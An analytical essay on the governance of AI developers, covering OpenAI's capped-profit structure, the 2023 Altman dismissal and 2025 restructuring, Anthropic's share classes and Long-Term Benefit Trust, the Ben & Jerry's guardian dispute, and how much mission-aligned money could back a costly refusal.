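### Profits capped at a hundred times the investment

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. It capped what both groups could earn, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. In an example from the news site TechCrunch, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that investor's stake produced $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million.

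The cap did little to reduce return pressure, because investors kept all the gains below it. A fund could have made twenty times its money on OpenAI, a great success by venture standards, and reached only a fifth of the limit.

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $1 billion cap would grow to about $6.2 billion in ten years.

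According to OpenAI, only a minority of directors could own stakes, and directors who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she thought OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors," Piedmont Exedra reported. The first backers included a charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures, according to Fortune (2019).

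Microsoft separately invested $13 billion in OpenAI through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's supercomputers. It also had an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could sell its own, and gained a role in "major decisions" that affected this business. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

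### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors, and it made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

The trial has made the directors' reasons clearer. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unsuited to developing AI safely. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until Altman's allies no longer dominated the board. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The directors therefore dismissed Altman because they distrusted him, not to refuse a customer or a release, though directors can hardly judge whether to refuse either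 if they cannot trust the chief executive's information.

By Saturday, a planned sale of up to $1 billion of employees' shares was at risk. A group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The previous sale, in April, had valued the company at $27 billion, according to Clark in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*. Three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

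Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal. On Saturday he told his lawyers to prepare the paperwork for a new company that could employ Altman's team, according to California Insider. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

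On Sunday, negotiations over Altman's return stalled on who should sit on the board. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually joined the threat (Gioino, *Harvard Law*, 2026). Sutskever was among them. He said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023).

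Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, an outcome the executives considered incompatible with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible for a charity meant to benefit humanity, and a board willing to let the company fail is hard to threaten. But Microsoft was offering to hire OpenAI's employees, so OpenAI's collapse would probably have moved their work to a conventional company instead of stopping it.

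Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The Information reported that the employees' share sale was going ahead again by the next day. Sutskever told the jury that he had changed his vote, which he called "a Hail Mary," because he feared the company would be destroyed.

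### Who forced the board to give in?

Mollman (2023) reported that investors, led by Microsoft, pushed for Altman's return. Microsoft's strongest leverage was as a supplier and possible employer. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman's team from joining Google or Musk's xAI or starting a rival, and that he had also wanted to help the board keep control of its employees. Whatever he intended, his offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave far more believable, because they could all go to one company that already had computers and a license to use OpenAI's technology.

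The employees had a lot of money at stake. A $1 billion share sale came to about $1.3 million for each of 770 people, although former employees and some investors could also sell. Shares worth $1 million in April would have sold for about $3.2 million at the new price, but might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees, along with suppliers like Microsoft, "superstakeholders" because they own a claim on future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. A company can carry on when an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision sells, but not when nearly all its researchers leave. By this account, OpenAI carefully limited its shareholders' power but gave its staff the same interest in a high share price and a much stronger means of defending it.

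According to the chapter, this explanation is partly speculation. Employees may have liked Altman or resented the board's secrecy. They were also threatening to leave behind the shares they hoped to sell, so the threat would have served their financial interests only if the board gave in. Sutskever said he was not worried about his own stake.

The directors also made mistakes. Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had relied on Murati's accounts without checking them with the others involved. Altman testified that the board gave him little justification, Quartz (2026) reported, and Nadella could not get a clear explanation either. A board with better evidence and a prepared public case might have won over enough staff to keep Altman out, so the episode doesn't prove that financial pressure will always defeat directors without a stake.

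Venture funds had the least formal power of anyone involved, since they had no seats on the board. But Thrive and its partners were about to pay employees directly for their shares. Thrive didn't need to make a threat, because everyone could see that the price depended on whether Altman came back.

Employees can also push a company toward restraint. Google's staff did so in 2018, and Anthropic's investors worried about alienating employees if the company gave in to the Pentagon. Employees who own shares have a reason to care about growth, but their beliefs about the company can matter more to them.

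*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers linking some of employees' shares to the company's safety record. A researcher might receive 1,000 shares after three years if the company met its safety goals, but only 600 if it had a serious accident. But somebody would have to measure safety, and that person would have great influence over everyone's pay. Some harms may also take much longer than three years to appear. Developers could avoid the problem by paying more in cash, but most start-ups offer shares because they can't afford to.

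After the crisis, OpenAI lost many of the people who cared most about safety. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded the team he had helped lead, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another safety team that OpenAI dissolved that year, told the jury that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She also saw the company focus more on products, though that change began before the dismissal.

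### New money, new conditions

OpenAI still needed far more capital, and investors soon used that need to challenge its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit structure within two years. Their money bought only about 4% of the company, too little to win an ordinary shareholder vote.

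OpenAI, in turn, asked investors in the round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The Information reported that the request was not contractually binding, and one large investor said it would not stop them from funding a rival. If investors had complied, safety-focused competitors would have had fewer sources of money. Many investors now own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request evidently had limited effect.

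In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, but it could reduce its contribution by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. To remove that pressure to restructure, mission-aligned investors would have had to replace the $10 billion, more than 1,300 times what the three foundations had spent on Anthropic shares.

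Management and investors wanted much the same thing, so these conditions don't show that investors forced an unwilling management to change. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) presented the change as a way to strengthen both the company and the nonprofit. OpenAI later said the new arrangement would help it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission." The deadlines made it expensive for anyone else to delay the change.

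### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control over the company. Former employees and civil society groups objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had the power to challenge the plan in court. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

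| | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft's position | A capped return and no rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most valuable work | 27% of the shares, no cap, and rights to technology developed after AGI |
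| Nonprofit's control | Control of the for-profit company through its own board | Power to appoint the company's directors and block unsafe releases |

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is a public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general required the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. This is a stricter duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have.

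Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after talks with the two attorneys general. Public officials who had invested nothing thus preserved some of the control that the 2024 plan would have removed.

The people who hold these powers are less independent than the rules suggest. At the time of the trial, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who thinks such guardians can harm both investors and the mission, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board.

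It is also unclear whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the Foundation's stake, Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion, about ten times its investment. If Microsoft's returns had been capped at 100 times its investment, the nonprofit would have received nothing from Microsoft's share until that share had produced $1.3 trillion. Some earlier investors would have reached their caps much sooner. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received. When Microsoft's lawyer said the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it couldn't afford, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

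Musk asked the court to enforce the original charitable purpose, but in May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI. He said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). His $38 million in donations had given him no shares, and under Delaware law a donor generally cannot sue to enforce the duties of a charity's directors. A donor who wants lasting influence would need to secure it in a contract before donating.

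### Could friendly money have saved the board?

In 2023 the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no money to deal with the consequences. Suppose a mission-aligned investor had offered that weekend to buy the employees' $1 billion of shares at the agreed price, whoever ran the company. Employees would then have had one less reason to demand Altman's return. If OpenAI was worth only $50 billion without him, the investor would have lost about $420 million. That loss would have been the kind of sacrifice Oehmke and Opp's model requires, and perhaps more useful than another donation for research.

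Money from a mission-aligned investor probably wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power, and the investor could not have bought the employees' trust, so many might have sold their shares and left anyway. The 2017 grant could not help either, because it was meant to fund three years of work.

The Foundation is much richer than the 2023 board was. Selling 1% of its shares at the October 2025 valuation would have raised $1.3 billion, more than the whole employee sale, although a buyer could be hard to find during a crisis. Much of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. A recent round of its grants totaled $40.5 million, about 0.03% of its stake.

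But this wealth also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid decisions that would lower OpenAI's value. If holding back a model cut that value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. Its directors might sincerely conclude that releasing the model would do more good. This conflict was weaker under the old rules, because the nonprofit received little until investors had reached their caps.

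Even a Foundation willing to accept that loss could not force researchers to stay. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and in 2023 most of the staff threatened to leave in support of the chief executive. In both cases, other investors were willing to fund the work elsewhere. Anyone trying to block a model at OpenAI would therefore have to persuade enough of the staff, as well as the people with votes. Otherwise, a competitor could hire the team and build the same model.

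## Do legal safeguards protect a refusal better than friendly shareholders?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep the company running without its staff. Anthropic had adopted its own safeguards a few months earlier and revised them before its shares began trading in November 2026. These safeguards protect the company's leaders from outside shareholders who want more profit, but also leave friendly shareholders with almost no power.

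### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's share classes separate voting rights from rights to profits. The table combines information from the company's October 2026 prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
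| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

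Selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. A founder who gives away 98% of their other shares still helps decide how to vote the Class F share. Founders who keep their pledges to give away most of their stock will therefore have less to lose from a refusal but the same power over it. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new share was meant to help shield them from pressure by outside shareholders.

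The trust's role is to protect Anthropic's mission. At first it could elect only one of five directors, but its powers grew as the company raised money, and it now elects four of seven. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

Anthropic picked the first five trustees in 2023. They included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. By October 2026, one seat was empty and the other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter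 about AI, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Who could stop a refusal, or insist on one?

Suppose Anthropic's executives turn down a contract worth $5 billion a year. The board could order them to accept it or replace the chief executive, but the trust elects most of the board. Shareholders who want the contract could not force it through by voting. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote." A friendly investor with 10% of an ordinary company could protect the executives far less.

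The structure is less useful when the executives want the contract and the trustees don't. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but they can act only by choosing directors who would refuse it. Fried and Reiter think the trust can remove its directors at any time without giving a reason, though the trust agreement may restrict this. Even so, the company could sign the contract before new directors took their seats.

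Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the LessWrong user loops (2026). Fried and Reiter report that some major transactions required five days' notice. Neither account mentions a notice requirement for ordinary contracts or product releases.

It isn't clear who makes Anthropic's final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had found no explicit rule in the prospectus sending such decisions to the board. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trust cannot veto releases, and the company's share structure doesn't prevent later managers from signing a contract that earlier managers turned down.

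The trust's majority may also be less independent than it looks. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, among the trust's four directors in April 2026. If they are right, one of the four had a personal stake worth billions of dollars. In October, loops listed her as the ordinary shareholders' choice and inferred that the trust had elected Chris Liddell. One of the trust's seats was vacant at the time, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so the trust's three directors could have lost to the other three if he had voted against them.

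An earlier charter limited the trust's directors further. Matters listed in a private agreement required approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director investors had elected. The trust's directors held four of seven seats, or 57%, so they could not have approved these matters alone. loops found no such rule in the September 2026 charter.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss them and their directors. Anthropic's legal advisers described this as "a kind of failsafe" and wrote that the required majority would rise over time. The company didn't reveal the percentage. Fried and Reiter call the rule a kill switch. They report that each of the seven co-founders owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic in early 2026, or just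 under 14% in total. If every share counted equally, the founders alone could have blocked a change to the trust only if it required the support of more than about 86% of shares.

The listing appears to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

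If the founders support a refusal, the new rule protects it better than the old one, because venture funds can no longer band together to remove trustees who agree with it. But the trustees are in a weaker position if they want restraint and the founders don't. They could elect directors to stop a release, but the founders and employees could then overrule them. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and employees together held more. The founders and employees therefore have far more money at stake than the trustees, although they may also know more about the model.

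### What Anthropic told buyers about profit and mission

Anthropic told buyers that it must balance their financial interests with other people's interests and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law gives no formula for this balance. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit only 20% weight. Directors could also put profit first every time, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no rule requiring them to ignore profit in safety decisions.

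Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. OpenAI was much blunter with the investors in its capped-profit company, advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

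Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could make some investors pay less for its shares. Any such effect was too small to spoil the listing, and the price rose during the first two days of trading. Investors have also grown used to having few votes. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not have caused the gains, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

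### What can a friendly shareholder still do?

A mission-aligned investor who buys Class A shares today can vote, but the vote will almost never affect the outcome. One exception is when no majority of the founders agrees, in which case the Class F share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders favor it by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes.

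Outside votes will also count for more if the founders leave and the Class F share disappears. Class A holders could then elect three directors, though the trust would still elect the other four. A patient investor could hold shares until then, but many of today's safety-minded shareholders may have sold by that point, and the buyers may not share their views.

Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have neglected the balance between profit and mission. Even the smallest of the three stakes that foundations bought in 2024, the Nathan Cummings Foundation's, was worth about fourteen times the $2 million minimum required to sue, at the listing price. But the law protects directors in ways that make it equally hard to force a company to refuse a contract and to sue it for refusing one. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust's original terms also let groups of shareholders enforce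 the trust if they had owned enough stock for long enough.

Founders currently control the vote, so friendly shareholders' votes make almost no difference. Founders can refuse without those votes, and can ignore them if they stop caring about the mission. Friendly shareholders may matter more as a source of new money, which voting control doesn't provide.

### Why a guardian might give in

A guardian that controls the board still depends on the people who supply money, computing power and skilled work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, drew this lesson from OpenAI's crisis. It concluded that a drift from social purpose toward profit may be "inevitable," and left open whether Anthropic could keep its mission.

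Anthropic's record since then gives some support to each side. In one week in February 2026, it refused the Pentagon's terms and dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The refusal shows that a developer can resist pressure at least once, but a company could still make some costly decisions while drifting from its mission over ten years. Anthropic's Class E shares also give the employees the chapter calls superstakeholders a formal vote on limited matters.

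In an article for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, Gad Weiss of New York University asks whether the theory behind "aligned structuring" is sound. He uses the term for arrangements that give control to outsiders committed to safety, limit investors' profits, or loosen directors' duties to shareholders. He doesn't judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's version, because two companies are too few to generalize from.

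One objection to legal safeguards is that they change formal control but leave informal influence largely alone. A cloud company that supplies a developer's computers can put pressure on it with or without a vote, which is a reason to reduce that dependence as well, for example by using several suppliers. But formal control also limits what informal pressure can achieve. Some of Anthropic's investors complained about its dispute with the Pentagon, but none of them could replace the board.

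Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from lack of competence. A trustee with no shares has no financial reason to release an unsafe model, but may understand the model less well than the founder who wants to release it. Anthropic's trustees can partly address this by electing directors who know the technology. They would still depend on the company's staff for most of their information, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

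Weiss is right that a cap on profits can also discourage patience. Suppose an investor will receive $80 million if a company releases a model now, but is equally likely to receive $40 million or $200 million if the company waits for better safeguards. Waiting is worth $120 million on average, so the investor favors it. A cap of $100 million lowers that average to $70 million, and the investor then prefers the immediate release. In other cases the large payoff comes from recklessness, and a cap makes the investor more cautious.

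Weiss sees little need for special legal forms, since directors of a conventional company can defend caution as good for long-term value, and courts would probably accept that. This defense would cover a refusal that might pay for itself through a better reputation. It wouldn't help directors who admit that the company will never recover the money it gives up by refusing, and for them the duties of a public benefit corporation matter. Weiss suggests that special legal forms may do more to advertise a company's commitment to safety than to enforce it.

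### The Ben & Jerry's boycott

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, which they consider the first business to give self-appointed guardians the power to override investors.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and listed it in 1984. Like Anthropic's founders, they kept control through a special class of shares, but this didn't keep the company independent. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it.

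To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual eleven-seat board. Unilever would appoint two directors, and the other nine would be independent and choose their own successors. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The independent directors later told a court that in 2008 they had objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had agreed to keep it open. If so, they persuaded Unilever to give up savings for the sake of the mission.

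The public conflict was about Israel. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there, and Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors publicly objected that this wasn't their position.

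Shareholders who care about more than money can punish a refusal as well as support one. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. The company soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, but it had also just published disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused.

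Zinger sued, and Unilever reversed the guardians' decision before his license ran out. In a June 2022 settlement, it gave him ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under Hebrew and Arabic names.

The independent directors sued Unilever the next month. They settled that December in return for promises that included buying almonds from Palestinian farmers and paying $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. They did not get the Israeli business back. In 2024 they sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement.

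In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that also counted past service, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

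### Were the guardians too strong or too weak?

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They count OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as a second case, because it endangered the investors' money and many safety-minded researchers later left. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

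Fried and Reiter trace the danger to guardians being accountable to no one, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting society. Ben & Jerry's directors had a list of eleven priorities, mainly about sustainability, charity and farming, and a charter that called the mission "nonpartisan." Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott was inconsistent with both. Anthropic's purpose is far vaguer than that list, so its trustees could use it to justify almost anything.

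But the same events suggest that the guardians had too little power. Unilever controlled the business and the chief executive, so it could sell the Israeli rights over the directors' objections. OpenAI's directors formally controlled the company but could not keep its staff. Fried and Reiter partly concede this point when they suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their own power. Guardians with more secure rights, or a better plan, might have succeeded, but they would also have been more dangerous if their judgment was poor.

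Three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open conflict, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians can work well for long periods, but expect the risk to grow as new people and political issues replace the ones the founders had in mind.

Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's original kill switch as a sensible compromise, since trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid unreasonable decisions. They don't expect investors to use it when humanity is really in danger. This assumes that investors would recognize the danger and agree about it, but Anthropic's investors could not agree on whether the company should accept the Pentagon's terms. Since the listing, the compromise has depended on founders and employees instead, and outside investors appear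 to have lost the protection that made Fried and Reiter rate Anthropic as the safer investment.

They also argue that if one developer gives up a profitable project for its mission, competitors without guardians will take it over, so guardians at one or two companies may do society little good. The same argument applies equally to friendly shareholders. The Pentagon, for example, replaced most of its classified use of Claude within about seven months. Better legal protection would have made Anthropic's refusal more secure, but it would not have changed what its competitors were willing to sell.

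### What can Novo Nordisk and Bosch show?

Optimists can point to similar arrangements at older companies. Foundations control many successful Danish businesses, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Fried and Reiter reply that these arrangements avoid the conflict an AI developer faces.

| | Who controls it | Outside investors? | How the mission depends on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
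| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Yes | Profits pay for medical research and other grants |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Profits support a school |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No, though the founder's descendants have 7% of the votes | Profits support a charitable foundation that owns about 94% of the shares |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors, and founders with 50.1% of the general vote | Yes | The mission may require giving up profit |

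The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give Novo Nordisk a stable basis and to support research, hospitals and humanitarian work. Higher profits help it do both, so the foundation and ordinary shareholders want much the same thing. Hershey's trustees have an even clearer duty to keep the school funded. Bosch has almost no outside shareholders who could object if it gave up income.

These companies still show that people who choose their own successors can control a large business for a long time without ruining it. Fried and Reiter also accept that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's control deters takeover bids and makes campaigns by activist investors nearly impossible. Anthropic needs that kind of protection if a refusal lowers its share price. But a few famous successes are weak evidence of how the average foundation-owned company performs, and none of these companies shows that its controllers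 would turn down a large, lawful source of income to benefit the public.

A drug maker that holds back a dangerous product is also in a different position from an AI developer that does the same. Regulators have to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, so the drug maker's competitors face similar delays. Meanwhile, its approved drugs can bring in enough cash to pay for research. An AI developer that chooses to delay a model may see a competitor release a similar one while it is still paying for computing power.

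By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, so it could survive a lean year. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly or raise more money to meet those commitments.

Anthropic's share structure cannot make anyone invest in the company. If a costly refusal slowed its growth and it had to raise another $50 billion, investors could demand a lower share price or a weaker Long-Term Benefit Trust, much as OpenAI's investors made some of their money depend on a restructuring. The founders and trustees would have the legal right to reject those terms, but they could use it only if someone else was willing to provide the money. A mission-aligned investor could do more to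 protect a refusal by funding Anthropic at that moment than by buying its shares on the stock market today.

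## How much mission-aligned money is there, and how independent is it?

An investor who wanted to fund Anthropic through a costly refusal today would need far more money than its first backers did. The $124 million that Tallinn's group supplied in 2021 is less than 0.1% of the roughly $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026. According to Zinner, the company expected to keep about another $117 billion from its listing and an accompanying private sale, which would reduce the 2021 round's share to about 0.05%.

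### One year's computing bill

Anthropic spends more on computing power than on anything else, and it reserves much of that power years ahead. Published totals for these commitments differ because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Both used the October prospectus, which left the overall figure blank. A week later, Anthropic filled it in at $895.4 billion, including deals signed since the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A further amendment raised it to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

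Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, so the remaining three and a quarter years average about $117 billion a year.

Charitable budgets are much smaller. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that $40 billion a year would equal four or five Gates Foundations, which implies that the Gates Foundation spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In late 2025, Forbes put Dustin Moskovitz's personal fortune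 at $11 billion and the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, at about $10 billion.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of Anthropic's $70.7 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, planned spending in 2026 | At least $1 billion | 1.4% |
| Coefficient Giving, grants in 2026 | $2 billion | 2.8% |
| Gates Foundation, one year's spending | $8–10 billion | 11–14% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune and foundation, spent once | $21 billion | 30% |

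Nearly all this money also has other uses. About half of Coefficient's 2026 total is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities, and Moskovitz and Tuna have given more to global health than to any other cause.

Most of Anthropic's money comes from customers, so a mission-aligned investor would only have to replace the revenue lost to a refusal. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. A refusal that cost 5% of sales would leave a gap of $3.4 billion a year, which is more than Coefficient's budget. Coefficient could have covered the Pentagon contract's $100 million a year twenty times over, but Anthropic didn't need help replacing it.

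Buying shares costs less in the end than giving the money away, because the buyer can sell them later. If an investor paid $3.4 billion for shares that the market valued at 10% less, she would lose $340 million, which several philanthropists could afford. But she would need the whole $3.4 billion available, and Anthropic would have to need it. By Tully's count, Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. Together with the $117 billion from the share sales, that would pay for more than three years of computing at the first year's rate, even with no revenue.

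Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. This also leaves the company some room to turn down revenue, whoever its shareholders are.

### Why $2 billion went further in 2021

Coefficient's $2 billion would have covered Anthropic's first funding round sixteen times over and its May 2023 round more than four times. It would have covered 57% of the March 2025 round but only 3% of the May 2026 round, enough to buy about 0.2% of the company. Coefficient's giving roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's largest round of the year grew fivefold, from $13 billion to $65 billion.

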